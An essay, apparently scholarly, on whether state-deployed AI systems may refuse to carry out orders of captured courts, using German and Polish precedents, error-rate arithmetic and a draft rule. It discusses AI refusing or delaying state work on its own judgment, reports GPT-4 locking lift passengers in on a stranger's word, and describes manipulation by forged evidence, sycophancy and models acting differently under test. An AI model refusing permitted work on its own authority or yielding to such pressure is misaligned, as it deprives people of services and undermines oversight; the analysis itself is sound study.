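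Not everyone accepts that a constitutional mandate entitles one court to judge another. According to *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its December 2025 judgment against Poland, Union law precludes "any external review" of the Court of Justice's decisions within its exclusive jurisdiction. If Germany's Federal Constitutional Court lacks standing to judge the Court of Justice, an AI system surely lacks it too.

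The best reply is that declining to help needs less authority than overruling. When the German court rejects a European rule, every German official must stop applying it, including those who think it valid. An AI system that declines to send a batch of letters binds nobody, and it needs no constitutional mandate to do so, just as a print shop needs none to turn down a job. Reporting a doubt takes even less authority. The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg allows national judges to do that, provided they bring their doubts to it.

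This reply suits a private assistant better than a system that works for the state. A customer turned away by one print shop can go to another, but a bailiff may not choose which evictions to carry out, because he accepted an office that other people depend on. A system that issues summonses for a court is more like the bailiff. The legislature or the authority that installed it would have to give it permission to decline. They could do this by adopting the draft rule in a statute or a contract, and the system would then be using a power that the state had granted in advance. But a government that intends to capture its courts will not agree to such a rule, and one that has already captured them can repeal it.

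Kolt and colleagues attribute the advantages of having AI follow the law mainly to the law's public legitimacy. In a democracy, accountable institutions make the law openly. This reason for following a court weakens once a government has filled the court with loyalists. The AI system does not gain the legitimacy the court loses, so although it has a reason to stop helping, it still has no right to govern.

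### How often an alarm would be wrong

An AI system could also be mistaken about a court, and because failed courts are rare, most of the courts it flags as failed might be sound. Suppose, for illustration, that one court in 1,000 has failed, and that a system's check flags 90 per cent of failed courts but also 2 per cent of sound ones. If the system checks 100,000 courts, it will flag 90 of the 100 that have failed and 1,998 of the 99,900 that are sound. Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged courts, or 4.3 per cent, will have failed.

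Additional alarms strengthen the evidence of failure if they are independent. A failed court is 45 times as likely as a sound one to trigger an alarm (90 per cent against 2), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 45. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to 2,025 to 999 after two alarms (a probability of 67 per cent), and reach about 91 to 1 after three (99 per cent).

Copies of one model learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes, so their alarms are not independent. If every copy always gives the same answer, a thousand alarms are no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 4.3 per cent. If a second copy instead repeats every correct alarm and half of the false ones, two alarms raise the probability to about 8 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the copies were independent. Asking another company's product may not help much either. Kolt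 expects developers to build most legal agents on a handful of base models, so agents that look different could have highly correlated errors.

Human institutions have a milder form of this problem. The two European courts that found unlawful appointments at Poland's Constitutional Tribunal both drew on the Tribunal's own rulings of December 2015, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would provide. It is still strong evidence, because those rulings were public, specific and made by people in a position to know.

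The objection from error is strongest against a system that routinely scans the world's courts for failure. The figure of one in 1,000 applies to a court about which nothing specific is known. If a government has just dismissed half of a court's judges before the end of their terms, the probability that the court has failed is perhaps 20 per cent, and a single alarm raises it to 92 per cent. The check must rely on evidence other than the dismissals, or they would count twice. A check that is nearly useless for routine scans can therefore work well after a documented event has given people a reason to look.

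### What each mistake costs

Someone who accepts these figures may still think that wrongly abandoning a sound court is so harmful that no realistic evidence could justify the risk. Whether they are right depends on what abandoning the court involves.

Let p be the probability that the court has failed, L1 the loss from ending deference to a sound court, and L2 the loss from continuing to defer to a failed one. Ending deference has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L1, because it does harm only if the court is sound. Continuing has an expected loss of p × L2. Deference should therefore end when p × L2 is greater than (1 − p) × L1, or equivalently when p is greater than L1/(L1 + L2).

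The threshold is 10 per cent if L1 and L2 are in the ratio 1 to 9, and 90 per cent if the ratio is 9 to 1. Since L1 depends on what the system does after it stops deferring, a mild fallback can have a much lower threshold than a drastic one. If the court turns out to be sound, waiting three days before carrying out an order to cancel an election does little harm, while ignoring everything the court has decided, including divorces and debts, does a great deal of harm. The ratios below are assumptions too, and the last column uses the figures from the example of one failed court in 1,000.

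| Response | Ratio of L1 to L2 | Threshold | Independent alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the suspicion to the human body | 1 to 99 | 1% | One (4.3%) |
| Delay a step that would be hard to reverse | 1 to 9 | 10% | Two (67%) |
| Stop acting on any of the court's rulings | 9 to 1 | 90% | Three (99%) |

The formula is easy to abuse, because whoever estimates L2 can control the threshold. Suppose a user persuades the system that the survival of democracy is at stake and that L2 is therefore 9,999 times as large as L1. The threshold falls to 0.01 per cent, which is below the 0.1 per cent of courts assumed to have failed to begin with. The system would then have to stop deferring to all courts, even if there had been no alarms. People should therefore fix the ratio for each kind of response in advance, and the system shouldn't revise it during a conversation.

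Both losses should also count only the difference the system makes. If officials will send the cancellation notices by hand anyway, the system's help adds little to the damage and L2 is small. L2 is largest when no officials are left to do the work, but that is also when the system's refusal would come closest to a veto.

### False evidence and the power to refuse everywhere

A rule that lets people question a court will attract people who want to escape its rulings. Alter observes that the German approach encourages litigants to present their own interests as constitutional complaints, and that the German judges regularly retreat from their bolder claims because they do not want to become a tool of provocateurs. An AI system would face many more such people. Unlike a litigant, who gets one hearing before judges who can question him and remember his last case, a user can try a thousand versions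 of a forged report on different copies of a model and publish the one that worked.

Models can be unreliable interpreters even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4, a model from 2023, in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. An earlier passenger had told it that the government had ordered everyone to stay where they were because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in and released them only after being told that some time had passed. It had only the earlier passenger's word that the order existed. In a larger test with 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations, He and colleagues found that interpreters often disagreed about whether a response complied with the same rule. Rewriting ambiguous rules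 significantly reduced the disagreement, as did telling the interpreters which method of interpretation to use.

That experiment varied the rules and the instructions, but not the pressure on the models. Kolt and colleagues cite research on pressure, including work from 2024 and 2026 on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on prompts that get round a model's safety rules. They add that models often recognise when someone is testing them and then behave differently, so a good result in a test about captured courts might not hold in ordinary use. Newer models may do much better than GPT-4, but people who want to mislead them will also have newer models to use. These findings concern models' general behaviour, so any error rate for judgments about courts based on them would be a guess. A developer could measure that rate by giving a model the same appointment records many times,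 with and without a user who insists, flatters or threatens, and counting how often the verdict changes.

Even a correct refusal can be a problem if the AI system does enough of the state's work. If 20 of a pension office's 400 clerks refuse to carry out an order, the office can give their files to the other 380, and the order still takes effect, with some delay and embarrassment. If one AI system does the work of all 400, its refusal blocks the order entirely. The 1974 dissenters' complaint that "inapplicable" was another word for "void" would be justified here, since it hardly matters whether an order is legally valid if nobody carries it out.

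Obedience on this scale also carries risks. Kolt warns that AI agents could make "perfect enforcement" possible, in which the state detects and punishes even the smallest offence. People could then no longer resist an unjust law through civil disobedience, and those who wanted to challenge it in court might face penalties before they could be heard. He also expects such agents to give great legal power to whoever controls them, whether a company with business interests or a government that wants to silence its critics. The 20 clerks who refuse would help slow down such a government, although they would also inconvenience an honest one.

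Part of the remedy therefore lies outside the AI system. An administration with enough trained staff to do essential work by hand can keep functioning if the system wrongly refuses to work. Using several suppliers helps less than it seems to, because systems that all rely on the same register of failed courts would all refuse at the same time.

### One human body, and what happens if someone captures it

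Reserving the decision to one accountable human body addresses most of the worry about manipulation. A forger has to deceive people who can call the commission he is impersonating and who will hear the court's side before deciding. The body publishes its reasons, so outsiders can find its mistakes, and one correction reaches every copy of the system. This takes longer than letting the system decide, but the draft rule lets the system delay irreversible steps while it waits.

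Having a separate body decide whether a court has failed only partly answers the worry about scale. The veto still exists, but moving it to the body is an improvement because people know who made the decision and can challenge or replace them. However, if the body's finding can end the cooperation of every AI system in the administration, it becomes one of the most powerful institutions in the country, and anyone planning to seize power would want to control it.

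Poland's Constitutional Tribunal shows how a captured guardian can judge its own case. In Verfassungsblog's *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (2025), Wojciech Sadurski recounts how a new parliamentary majority resolved in March 2024 that the country needed a new constitutional court. President Andrzej Duda, who opposed the majority, sent its reform bill to the existing Tribunal, which found the bill unconstitutional. The body in the draft rule should therefore have no power to decide disputes about its own members or the law that governs it.

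If the body that judges courts were captured, it could refuse to find that a captured court had failed, which would leave people in the same position as if AI systems obeyed courts unconditionally. It could also find that a sound court had failed, which would be worse, because the government could then have every AI system ignore the judges who ruled against it. A finding of failure should therefore require broader agreement than a decision to leave a court alone.

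Requiring broader agreement also makes it easier for a government to block a correct finding. Suppose three institutions each appoint a third of the body's members, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being under the government's control, independently of the others. If a finding needs all three groups, the government can have a sound court condemned only by controlling all three, which has a probability of 0.1 per cent. But it can block a correct finding by controlling any one group, which has a probability of 27 per cent. If two groups out of three suffice, both probabilities are 2.8 per cent. In reality the institutions would not be independent, since a government that has taken over one is usually working on the next. This is the best argument for letting an institution outside the country appoint some of the members and for requiring their consent to every finding.

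If the body is captured, the system should not judge the body, because every objection to its judging courts applies to that too. A mechanical rule would be safer. The register could be set to reject any change that the outside members have not signed, so that expelling them would freeze it. Findings already made would stay in force, but the system would keep deferring to any court captured later. The draft rule allows the developer to limit this effect by making the refusal to help with torture or enslavement a separate limit. The system would then refuse such orders whatever a captured body said about the court that issued them.

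### How Poland's Constitutional Tribunal borrowed the German argument

Any published ground for refusing to follow a court also gives people with worse motives a pretext. On 2 March 2021, the Court of Justice ruled on appointments to Poland's Supreme Court. The ruling was one of a line of cases that let national judges review whether other judges had been lawfully appointed. On 29 March, as ruleoflaw.pl (2021) reports, Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki asked the Constitutional Tribunal to examine the treaty provisions behind such rulings. The Tribunal decided the case, K 3/21, on 7 October after five hearings, with two judges dissenting. Three people lawfully elected to the Tribunal in 2015 had never been allowed to take their seats.

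The Polish Constitutional Tribunal's *Assessment of the conformity to the Polish Constitution of selected provisions* (2021) uses familiar constitutional language to hold that the treaty's aim of an "ever closer union" violates the Polish constitution to the extent that European bodies act outside their powers, the constitution loses its supremacy, or Poland can no longer function as a sovereign and democratic state. In the later, practical part of the ruling, the Tribunal held that the treaty may not empower Polish courts to review the legality of a judge's appointment, or to refuse to treat someone as a judge because the appointment was defective.

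The Tribunal was also concerned about its own position. It warned that it might begin removing the EU Court of Justice's rulings from the Polish legal order if that court continued its "progressive activism". The activism it cited included questioning the status of the Tribunal's own judges.

Polish officials repeatedly cited German rulings. The Tribunal relied on its own 2005 accession judgment, which it described as agreeing in principle with the German and Danish courts. In a 2021 letter to the Speaker of the Danish parliament, Elżbieta Witek, Speaker of the Sejm, Poland's lower house, cited the German orders of 1974 and 1986 and the bond judgment of 2020. She argued that the Tribunal had not rejected the treaties but had defended them against content that the Court of Justice had added. Morawiecki had welcomed the bond judgment when it came out, calling it "one of the most important verdicts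 in the history of the European Union," according to *PM praises Germany's constitutional court ruling in press*, a report by the Polish press agency PAP.

Scholars disagreed about how similar the German and Polish rulings were. Verfassungsblog's *Whoever equates Karlsruhe to Warsaw is wildly mistaken* (2021), by Alexander Thiele, lists ten differences. For example, the German judges had rejected one bond programme, while the Polish ruling concerned central articles of the treaty and would apply to future disputes. The German judges had also wanted the Court of Justice to supervise the European Central Bank more strictly, whereas the Polish Tribunal wanted less European supervision. Damian Chalmers, who is critical of the Tribunal's composition and how it works, replied in the comments that the German judges had also rejected the Court of Justice's reading of the treaties, and that calling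 the two cases wildly different on this ground was "dancing on pinheads". Another reader thought the real difference was judicial independence, and warned that arguing only about doctrine could strengthen the Polish government's story.

That reader seems to be right. The differences Thiele identifies are real, but many are matters of degree, and a more careful drafter could have removed several of them. In Verfassungsblog's *This Was Not Just Another Ultra Vires Judgment!* (2021), two of the 27 retired Tribunal judges who had protested against the ruling deny that its purpose was to guarantee the supremacy of the constitution. Comparing the text of K 3/21 with German judgments cannot establish the ruling's purpose. It helps more to know who applied for it, who benefited and how the judges came to office.

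The German precedents probably made K 3/21 easier to defend, but the Polish government's motive was Luxembourg's scrutiny of Polish judges. The Tribunal had claimed the power to review the treaties since 2005, when its judges were independent, so it could have written much the same ruling without citing Germany. The German cases were useful in Witek's letter, which was for foreign readers. The bond judgment gave her a recent example of a respected court refusing to follow Luxembourg. If the German judges had allowed Luxembourg the margin of error they promised in *Honeywell*, she would have had to rely on older cases in which the German court claimed the power to refuse but did not use it.

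The Tribunal adopted the German court's language under different conditions. It declined to ask the Court of Justice first because it saw "no useful purpose" in asking. The applicant headed the government whose judicial reforms were under scrutiny, whereas the German cases began with traders and other private complainants. In 1974 the German court had asked for more protection of rights and said what would end its review. The Tribunal instead removed the right of people in Poland to have a judge check whether another judge was lawfully appointed. Alter argues that the German method works only with independent judges and a political culture in which governments obey the constitution, and the Tribunal's judges were not independent in 2021.

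A government could misuse a published rule for AI systems in the same way, by announcing that a court which ruled against it had failed the test. The best protection is to set requirements that are hard to fake. The draft rule already keeps the government out of the decision and requires the body to state what would end a suspension. The accused court should also be able to respond before the body decides. K 3/21 would have met none of these requirements.

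The case also shows a risk in letting a model apply the test by itself. In a side remark, the Polish Constitutional Tribunal doubted whether the Court of Justice was independent, because governments choose its judges and can reappoint them without limit. The Tribunal said its own judges serve a single nine-year term and have no need to please anyone. Those facts about the two courts are broadly accurate, so a model that compared the written rules could conclude that the Tribunal was more independent. That conclusion would be wrong, because the Polish government had broken the rules for filling the Tribunal's seats. A check for capture therefore has to compare the rules with what people did.

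### Obeying every court without exception

These objections make unconditional obedience to courts look attractive. It is predictable and uniform, nobody gains by forging evidence about a court, and the developer has no say in which judges the system obeys. Sound courts greatly outnumber captured ones, so a system that never refuses avoids the many false alarms in the example. Resisting a bad court remains the task of voters, officials and other judges, who have the standing that an AI system lacks.

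An AI system also has a conflict of interest, because courts will decide whether AI companies owe damages and whether a dangerous system must be shut down. A system allowed to doubt courts might doubt one of those courts, and would then be judging its own case, as the Polish Tribunal did. The draft rule therefore needs an exception under which the system always complies with a ruling that restricts, corrects or shuts down the system itself, and treats a ruling against its developer as binding whatever it suspects about the judges.

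The argument for obedience depends on people being able to correct a bad court, which a captured court can prevent. In the past, anyone who captured a court still needed thousands of officials to carry out its rulings, and some of those officials delayed, leaked documents or resigned. If AI systems do that work and obey every court, controlling a majority of the judges is enough to have the rulings carried out, and capturing a court becomes more valuable with each office the systems run. The voters and officials expected to resist would face a state that enforces its orders instantly.

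An AI system cannot always obey every court. On 6 October 2021 the Court of Justice ruled in *W.Ż.* that national judges must sometimes treat an unlawfully appointed judge's order as void. The next day the Polish Tribunal denied Polish judges the power to question such appointments. An AI system preparing files for a court in Kraków that week could have followed either ruling but not both. If its developer had told it always to prefer the national constitutional court, it would have obeyed the captured Polish Tribunal. Always preferring the Court of Justice would have given the right result in Poland, but it would also have meant siding with that court in its long dispute with Germany's independent constitutional court. Someone therefore has to choose between courts even under unconditional obedience. The developer does so when it ranks them, possibly years before anyone captures one. The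 draft rule instead leaves the choice to a human body, which makes it afterwards and can look at how the judges were appointed.
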